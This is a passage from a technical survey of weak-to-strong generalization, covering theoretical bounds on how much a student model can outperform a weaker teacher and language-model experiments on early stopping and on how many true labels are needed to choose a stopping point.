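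Experiments with language models usually change several kinds of strength at once. Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 to teach three larger GPT-2 models, and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to teach larger ones with 7 and 14 billion. On product reviews, larger students had a lower test loss, mostly because their bias was lower. Each family had a single teacher, so a lower student loss meant a larger gain. In the ridge example, the gain should instead fall to a floor as the student gets stronger. The results probably differ because larger pretrained models also have better features, which the ridge example leaves out.

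### The limit for a single student

Even perfect features don't allow an unlimited gain. Medvedev and colleagues prove this for any student that satisfies a condition called shrinkage optimality. A student S is shrinkage-optimal with respect to its teacher T if multiplying all its predictions by the same number a cannot bring them closer to the teacher's:

average of (S − T)² ≤ average of (aS − T)², for every a between 0 and 1.

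Gradient flow from zero satisfies this definition at every stopping time and with any features. Each of the student's coefficients lies between zero and the teacher's, so shrinking them all would move the student further from the teacher. Ridge regression also satisfies it, as does minimizing the loss over any convex class that contains the zero function. The definition also applies to a teacher if the target replaces T.

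If we treat predictors as points, as in the misfit theorem, the condition means that the triangle with corners 0, S and T has an angle of at least 90 degrees at S. The student therefore lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from 0 to T, and its lowest possible error is the squared distance from the target to that ball.

For an optimally trained teacher, the ball has radius ½√(1 − L_TE), and its centre is at a distance of ½√(1 + 3L_TE) from the target. Subtracting the radius from this distance and squaring gives

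L_ST ≥ ¼ · [√(1 + 3L_TE) − √(1 − L_TE)]² ≥ ¾ · L_TE².

Medvedev and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for every shrinkage-optimal teacher. The simpler version, with the factor ¾, equals the full bound when L_TE is ⅔. When the teacher's error is small, the full bound is close to L_TE².

In the two-direction example, L_TE is 0.10, so the full lower bound on the student's error is 0.0092 and the simpler one is 0.0075. The early-stopped student's best error, 0.0106, is above both. A student whose only feature is the target itself has an error of 0.01, which is also above both. Such a student always has an error of L_TE² under an optimally trained teacher, because it learns exactly 1 − L_TE times the target.

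A student can do slightly better with a slightly wrong feature. If its only feature has components (36, 1), it learns approximately (0.908, 0.025) and reaches the limit of 0.0092. The feature's small tilt towards the teacher lets the student retain more of the teacher's signal, and this gain outweighs the error the tilt adds.

Oliveira and Paquette prove a slightly stronger bound, L_ST ≥ L_TE², for their deterministic equivalents, with any activation, target and stopping time. In direction k, the students' average prediction misses at least a share ν/(λ_k + ν) of the target's coefficient, where ν is the eigenvalue at the edge of the teacher's capacity. The teacher's error is the average of these shares, weighted by the target's squared coefficients. The student's error is at least the weighted average of their squares, which is never less than the square of their weighted average.

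The student with feature (36, 1) has an error below L_TE² = 0.01, so the stronger bound cannot hold for arbitrary features. It applies only to an infinitely wide student whose units come from the same distribution as the teacher's. The two bounds never differ by more than a quarter. Some students described in earlier sections attain the quadratic rate.

### Good teachers and barely competent ones

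The limit allows a PGR close to 1. If the student's ceiling error is zero, the PGR is 1 − L_ST/L_TE, so a student with error L_TE² has a PGR of 1 − L_TE, which approaches 1 as the teacher improves. The table gives the limits for teachers of different quality. Its last column covers chains in which each student teaches the next.

| Teacher error | Lowest error for one student | Highest PGR for one student, zero ceiling | Lower limit for any chain |
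|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.00003 |
| 0.10 | 0.0092 | 0.91 | 0.0026 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.086 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

A teacher with an error of 0.90 is only slightly better than predicting zero, and no student in this theory can become accurate by learning from it, because the student's predictions will be too small. The target has an average square of 1. A shrinkage-optimal teacher's predictions have an average square of at most 1 − L_TE, which is 0.1 here, and the student's average square cannot exceed the teacher's.

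This matters less for classification, where only the sign of a prediction counts. Suppose the true label is +1 or −1, and the teacher predicts 0.1 times the label plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3. The teacher's squared error is 0.90, and it gets the sign right 63% of the time. A student that removes the noise predicts 0.1 times the label. Its squared error is still 0.81, but it classifies every input correctly. The limit therefore doesn't contradict Wu and Sahai's result, in which a teacher barely better than guessing produces a nearly perfect classifier.

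The limit also requires a teacher that cannot improve by shrinking its own predictions. A teacher that predicts (1.5, 0) for the target (1, 0) has an error of 0.25, but its student passes exactly through the target at about t = 1.1. Overfitting to noisy labels can make a real teacher overshoot like this. The theorem doesn't automatically cover a student with few weak labels, because the definition of shrinkage optimality averages over all inputs, not only the student's sample.

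### Chains of students

One could try to exceed the limit by training a chain of students, each on the previous one's predictions. The single-student bound doesn't apply to the whole chain, because the second student is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the first student but not necessarily with respect to the original teacher.

A weaker argument still works. No student's predictions have a larger average square than those of the model that taught it, so no student in the chain exceeds the original teacher's 1 − L_TE. Since the target's average square is 1, the triangle inequality gives

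L_ST ≥ [1 − √(1 − L_TE)]² ≥ ¼ · L_TE².

Medvedev and colleagues prove this for chains of any length, with any features and any stopping times.

A chain of students can have a lower error than the limit for a single student. In the two-direction example, if the first student's only feature points halfway between the teacher and the target, and the second student's only feature is the target, the second student has an error of 0.0057, compared with the single-student limit of 0.0092. With ten students whose features turn towards the target in equal steps, the error falls to 0.0032. A series of small turns loses less of the signal than one large turn.

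But choosing these features requires knowing the target. If all the students instead use the original two directions and eigenvalues, none can raise the first coefficient above 0.9, so their errors stay above 0.01. Two such students in a row, each stopped at t = 10, reach an error of 0.01002. For an accurate teacher, even an ideal chain only lowers the minimum error to about a quarter of the single-student limit, so the improvement remains quadratic.

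### Starting from a pretrained model

These limits don't apply to a student that fine-tunes an existing output layer, or to one whose penalty pulls it towards the pretrained model instead of towards zero. Such a student already knows much of the answer, and Medvedev et al. compare it to a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce colleagues' Chinese names from someone who speaks no Chinese.

In the geometric picture, the ball's diameter now runs from the student's starting predictions to the teacher's, and the ball may contain the target. In the two-direction example, suppose pretraining leaves the student at (1.3, 0), with an error of 0.09, barely below the teacher's 0.10. As the first coefficient moves from 1.3 towards 0.9, it passes the correct value of 1 at about t = 1.4. At that time the student has learned almost none of the teacher's mistake in the second direction, and its error is about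 0.00002. Full training would still bring the error to 0.10.

In this example, the starting model and the teacher err on opposite sides of the target, so moving from one towards the other cancels their errors. Pretraining does not guarantee opposite errors in general. If the student started at (0.8, 0), its first coefficient would never exceed 0.9, and its error would stay above 0.01.

Pretraining can also help by narrowing the student's search. In Awano and Suzuki's model, the student starts with a subspace that contains the target direction. If the subspace has 100 dimensions and the input has 10,000, the student needs about 1,000 weakly labelled examples to find the direction, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas any method without the subspace needs on the order of 10,000. This reduction depends on the student generating its own training inputs, and it does not necessarily make the student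 more accurate.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead models pretraining as a good starting direction. The true label is a fixed nonlinear function of the input's component along a target direction. The teacher and student use the same function, but each has its own direction, so the student is no more expressive than the teacher. The inputs are Gaussian and vary most along one direction. Pretraining finds this direction from unlabelled inputs, and the student starts there.

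The paper assumes that the nonlinear function has no linear or quadratic trend, which makes the target hard to learn from a starting direction far from it. It also limits the number of examples to a fixed multiple of the input dimension d. A random starting direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the target. Earlier work on the same kind of model showed that a student starting there makes essentially no progress under these conditions, even with true labels. This result doesn't apply to the student models that Medvedev and colleagues study, which succeed without pretraining because they have unlimited labels and only need to learn output weights.

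A pretrained student can do better if the direction of greatest variance is easy to detect and close to the target, the teacher's bias is small, and training takes small steps. The paper proves that such a student stays near the target throughout training. The bound on its expected squared distance from the target falls from its starting value towards a final level that depends on the step size and the teacher's bias.

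The theorem doesn't show that training on weak labels makes the student better than its teacher. It covers students that start in a region around the target. If the teacher is also in that region, the paper's inequalities imply that the teacher's squared distance from the target is at most half the final level guaranteed for the student. If the teacher is outside the region, the student was already closer to the target before it saw any weak labels. The region is also small, extending only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the target for three common activations, although simulations suggest that starting within about 50 degrees can be enough.

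In simulations with 2,000 training steps, a student whose starting direction had an overlap of 0.1 with the target never beat its teacher. Students that started with an overlap of at least 0.7 beat it quickly, but their errors later rose slowly towards the teacher's level. Early stopping therefore still helped these students. The theorem doesn't predict this late rise, because it only gives an upper limit on the error.

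The paper also tested 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B as students, with one-billion-parameter models from the same families as teachers. The students learned to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. Early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their teachers. Later checkpoints did better than their teachers, and student accuracy eventually levelled off with some fluctuation.

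These results are good evidence that pretraining matters, but they test a different advantage from the one in the theorem. Each student trained only a linear output layer on frozen features, so the checkpoints differed in the quality of their features, not in how close their initial predictions were to the target. A student's accuracy also correlated strongly with that of a linear classifier trained on the same checkpoint's features (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data), as expected if better features drive the gain. Every student trained for a single pass through the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether better-pretrained students could safely train for longer.

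## Evidence from language models and the choice of a stopping point

Most language-model experiments on weak-to-strong generalization fix the length of training in advance, so they can't show whether a student should have stopped sooner. In 2023, however, Burns and colleagues looked into this by tracking the accuracy of students from the GPT-4 family on true labels while the students trained on weak ones.

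### How quickly the students overtrained

The clearest decline in accuracy came in reward modelling, where a student learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. During a single pass through the weak labels, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout if it was close in size to its teacher, but if it was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked typically raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, which is large relative to the usual PGR of about 10%.

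On the language datasets, students trained for two passes over the data. Stopping at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on true labels gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was best. The weak-label rule therefore captured only about a third of the possible improvement. These gains are medians over many pairs of models and may be slightly too high, because the same noisy test scores were used both to pick the best checkpoint and to measure its accuracy.

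The timing of the decline in reward modelling fits Medvedev and colleagues' filter account, because ordinary label noise doesn't cause overtraining when a student sees each example only once.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, stopping early increased the students' gain over their teachers, but at these training lengths the students didn't need it to beat them. Nearly all did so, even though the reward models trained for their full pass and the chess students for five passes, both without early stopping. This supports a weaker claim than Awano and Suzuki's, which is that Burns and colleagues found early stopping necessary to prevent overfitting to the teacher.

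Burns and colleagues also tried other forms of regularization, including stronger weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and low-rank updates to the weights, and found no significant improvement. This is only weak evidence against the ridge-regression results, in which a penalty replaces early stopping. Those results concern an output layer trained from zero, while weight decay on a pretrained network also shrinks weights that hold useful knowledge. Burns and colleagues also penalized students for changing their answers when the inputs were rephrased. This encourages something close to the robustness in Lang and colleagues' theory, but it brought no improvement on the datasets tested.

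An added confidence loss worked better. It trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own predictions, rounded to a definite yes or no, so the student can keep an answer its teacher disagrees with. On the language datasets, when the gap between student and teacher was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to choose the stopping point raised PGR by 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. A change to the loss can thus provide much of the benefit of a well-chosen stopping time, as the theories predict, although they do not analyze this particular loss.

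### Later experiments on training length

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports the most direct follow-up. Its student models learned from about 4,000 weakly labelled examples to recognize harmless chatbot replies. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters taught three larger Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and the smallest GPT-2 model taught the three larger ones. In both families, more passes through the data lowered the students' accuracy on true labels and brought it closer to their teachers' accuracy.

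The largest student, GPT-2-XL, fell below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%. Copying alone can't explain this, because a perfect copy would match the teacher's accuracy. The student probably also memorized individual labels, since it made repeated passes over so few examples. Training the same student on true labels for the same number of passes would show how much of the decline came from the teacher's mistakes.

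Longer training also brought the students' confidence closer to their accuracy, because the teachers were better calibrated than the students. The best stopping time therefore depends on whether the goal is correct answers or reliable probabilities.

Many later experiments avoid the question of when to stop by keeping training short. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for example, includes single-pass runs. It also uses only 30 steps in one of its synthetic tests, citing the findings of Burns and colleagues as the reason.

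*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found gains that persist through long training, but it used weaker teachers while pretraining language models, which is a different setup. Most of the pretraining used 50 billion tokens (word fragments), and learning from a weaker teacher still helped when the teacher, the student and the comparison model each trained on 300 billion. Since the teacher also trained for longer, this doesn't test one student learning from a fixed teacher for six times as long. The small-gap students of Burns and colleagues, and those trained for only one pass, are still clearer examples of accuracy that doesn't decline.

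Two studies examined the order in which models learn from arithmetic data with deliberately wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), the training data contained errors such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485). By step 4,000, the language models answered nearly all of the mislabeled sums correctly. They memorized the wrong answers only later, so early stopping would have worked very well.

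*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order. Its models quickly fitted every training label and memorized the wrong ones faster than the correct ones. Most of the improvement in accuracy on new problems came later, so stopping early would have missed it. The pattern held for three optimizers.

Neither study used a weak teacher, whose errors would be more systematic than those in these studies. But together they show that even similar tasks can differ in whether a model learns the truth before the errors, as early stopping requires.

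### Telling the theories apart

A rise and fall in true accuracy is what the filter account predicts, but other accounts predict it too. A student might memorize individual examples, or long training might damage its pretrained features. Three comparisons would help to separate these causes:

- Train the same student for as long on true labels. If its accuracy also falls, the teacher's mistakes are not the only cause.
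- Replace the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones. If the decline is just as large, it doesn't depend on the pattern in the teacher's mistakes.
- Use new weakly labelled inputs at every step. If accuracy still falls, repetition isn't the cause.

A rise and fall in performance also doesn't show that early stopping is necessary. In the two-direction example, the student with a ridge penalty of 0.03 gets worse after about t = 8 but still ends with far less error than its teacher. And a run without a decline may have ended too soon. Without the penalty, the student's error falls until a little after t = 7, so an experiment that ended at t = 5 would show no overtraining.

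The theories differ more clearly in what they predict for a student trained to convergence. The table lists two quantities that an experiment could measure.

| Account | Misfit on new inputs at convergence | Effect of more weak labels on the fully trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues: early stopping as a filter | Zero | None, since labels are already unlimited and the student copies |
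| Charikar and colleagues: restricted class | Above zero if there is a gain | The guarantee becomes more precise |
| Dong and colleagues: different features | Above zero | The gain grows |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi: limited labels | Above zero until the labels determine the teacher | The gain can appear and then vanishes |
| Oh and colleagues: learned features | Above zero when overfitting is benign | The gain appears, then full training loses it in simulations |

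The misfit is informative only if training lasts long enough. In the two-direction example, the disagreement would eventually disappear, but the misfit falls only from 0.081 to 0.074 between t = 5 and t = 10, so the disagreement looks lasting.

Burns and colleagues found that larger student language models agreed less often with their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This could mean that strong pretrained models can't easily represent a small model's errors, as in the account of Charikar and colleagues, or only that they learn them slowly. Burns and colleagues suggest that these errors may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. Telling the two explanations apart would require much longer training runs on more data.

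Evidence on the number of labels suggests that the student copies its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher. This result fits the limited-label and filter accounts better than one in which more labels always help. But in a single pass over the data, more examples also mean more training steps. Separating the two effects would require comparing students that take the same number of steps on different numbers of distinct examples.

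The order in which the student learns the labels offers a more specific test. In the abundant-data theorem of Oh and colleagues, the student fits the correct labels before the wrong ones. An experimenter who has the true labels can check this by scoring the two groups separately throughout training. The filter account goes further for a student with fixed features, because the student's eigenvalues, computed before training, should predict which of the teacher's mistakes it will copy first. A correct prediction would be much better evidence for the account than another accuracy curve that rises and then falls.

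### Why weak labels cannot reveal the best stopping time

Experimenters usually decide when to stop by tracking the error on held-out examples, but if those examples have only weak labels, they can't detect when the student is copying the weak teacher's mistakes. In the two-direction example, they would choose the student at t = 500 over the one at t = 5, because the error on weak labels falls from 0.08 to almost zero, even though the true error rises from 0.0115 to 0.099.

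To see what information is missing, let S₁ and S₂ be the student's predictions at two stopping times, and L₁ and L₂ their true errors. Expanding the squares gives

L₂ − L₁ = average of S₂² − average of S₁² − 2 · average of f · (S₂ − S₁).

The average of f² appears in both errors and cancels. Anyone with enough unlabelled inputs can compute the first two averages, but not the last, which involves a product with the unknown target. From t = 5 to t = 500, the computable part adds 0.0995 to the true error and the unknown part subtracts 0.0121, so the error rises by 0.087.

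Comparing errors on weak labels amounts to putting the teacher T in place of f. The two comparisons are related by

L₂ − L₁ = (misfit₂ − misfit₁) + 2 · average of (T − f) · (S₂ − S₁).

The last term measures how far the student's later learning follows the teacher's error. Here the misfit falls by 0.081, but the last term adds 0.169, because nearly everything the student learns after t = 5 is the teacher's error.

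Using the same data more cleverly cannot fix this. Suppose the target were (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The best weight for the teacher's single unit would still be 0.3, so the teacher would still predict (0.9, 0.3), and its error would still be 0.10. The student would also make the same predictions throughout training, but its true error would now be 0.351 at t = 5 and 0.101 at t = 500.

| Target | Teacher error | Student error, t = 5 | Student error, t = 500 | Best policy |
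|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.0115 | 0.099 | Stop early |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.351 | 0.101 | Train to the end |

Even someone who knew the teacher's exact error could not tell which case applied. Anyone who stops at t = 5 without true labels is assuming that the target has little or no component in the slow direction. Oliveira and Paquette's mixed targets show the same dependence on the target within one network, since their components favor different stopping times.

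### What unlabelled data can and cannot identify

Li and Cai prove a general result of this kind for the student's gain over its teacher. With squared error,

gain = average of T² − average of S² − 2 · average of f · (T − S),

so unlabelled data leave one product with the target unknown here too.

The proof includes a case in which the gain changes sign. Let u, z and v be three independent coin flips, each +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v, and the student, which can't represent v, learns 2u + z. If the target is ½u + v, the student is worse than the teacher, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. If the target is −½u − v, the student is better, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. Everything except the target is the same in both cases, so any method without true labels will misjudge the sign of the gain at least half the time for at least one of the two targets, however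 much unlabelled data it uses.

Knowing exactly how the teacher trained can help determine the student's gain, because part of the target can then be recovered from the teacher's predictions. Li and Cai show that this knowledge is enough to determine the gain only if the student's predictions have no component in the directions that the teacher's training rule always discards. In the two-direction example, this condition holds only before training starts, when the student predicts zero, and after the student has copied the teacher completely, so the gain remains unknown at every useful stopping time.

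These theorems apply to squared error and linear learners, meaning students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. Gradient descent from zero is included only if the stopping time is fixed in advance. Li and Cai use the theorems to choose between teachers, or mixtures of teachers, for one fixed student. Choosing between stopping times changes the learner, so the theorems don't directly apply. The formula for L₂ − L₁ still applies, because it holds under squared error for any two sets of predictions, including those of a fine-tuned language model.

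### How many true labels are enough

Only one number in the comparison of two stopping times is unknown, and it can be estimated from a modest set of true labels. The estimate is the average of y · (S₂ − S₁) over the inputs that have a true label y.

In the two-direction example, suppose the two components of the input are independent and the true labels contain no noise. With n labels, the estimate of L₂ − L₁ for t = 5 and t = 500 has a standard error of about 0.57/√n. The true difference of 0.087 is twice the standard error when n is about 170, and label noise of variance 1 would raise the required n to about 340. Distinguishing t = 5 from t = 10 would take thousands of labels, but the errors at those times differ by only 0.0006, so the choice between them hardly matters.

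Li and Cai derive the general cost for their linear setting. To find the sign of one gain with failure probability δ, the number of true labels has to be of order

σ² · log(1/δ) / γ²,

where σ² is the noise variance and γ measures how far the gain is from zero. Halving that margin requires four times as many labels. The cost doesn't depend on the number of features the student uses.

Checking several gains at once requires more labels only if the gains depend on different aspects of the target. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for up to 256 identical comparisons. When the comparisons were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256. Checkpoints from a single run may be closer to the identical case. In the two-direction example, the student and teacher differ almost entirely in the second direction from t = 5 onwards,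 so the target's coefficient in that direction determines nearly all the later comparisons.

They also bound the excess error from using n true labels to choose the best weighted average of m candidate students. The expected excess error is at most v² · (m − 1)/n, where v² is an upper limit on the average squared label at any input. Applying the same bound to ten saved checkpoints, with labels of +1 or −1 and n = 1,000, gives an expected excess error of at most 0.009.

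The calculation is simpler for classification accuracy, because only inputs on which two checkpoints disagree can affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, an accuracy difference of 2 percentage points is twice its standard error with about 1,000 true labels.

Choosing a good stopping point depends on the right measure as well as the right labels. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned language models to act as agents and tested them on held-out questions after every pass through the data. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first pass, but task success always peaked in the third or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered success by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. This shows that a stopping rule based on loss can also end training too soon. The study provides little evidence about copying, because it doesn't establish that its teachers were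 weaker than its students.

True labels could be used for training instead of for choosing a checkpoint. Li and Cai show that combining true labels with weak labels can outperform any method that uses the true labels alone. This requires that the true labels be few compared with the number of directions the target effectively uses, and that the best mixture of weakly trained students capture most of the target.

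A random sample of true labels can also miss rare mistakes. If a teacher's systematic error affects one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 labeled inputs will include none of the affected ones about 37% of the time. The problem is worse if people can label only the easier inputs, as may happen when they supervise a model more capable than themselves. The labels then estimate the product with the target only on easy inputs, and the best stopping time for those inputs may be wrong for the hard ones.
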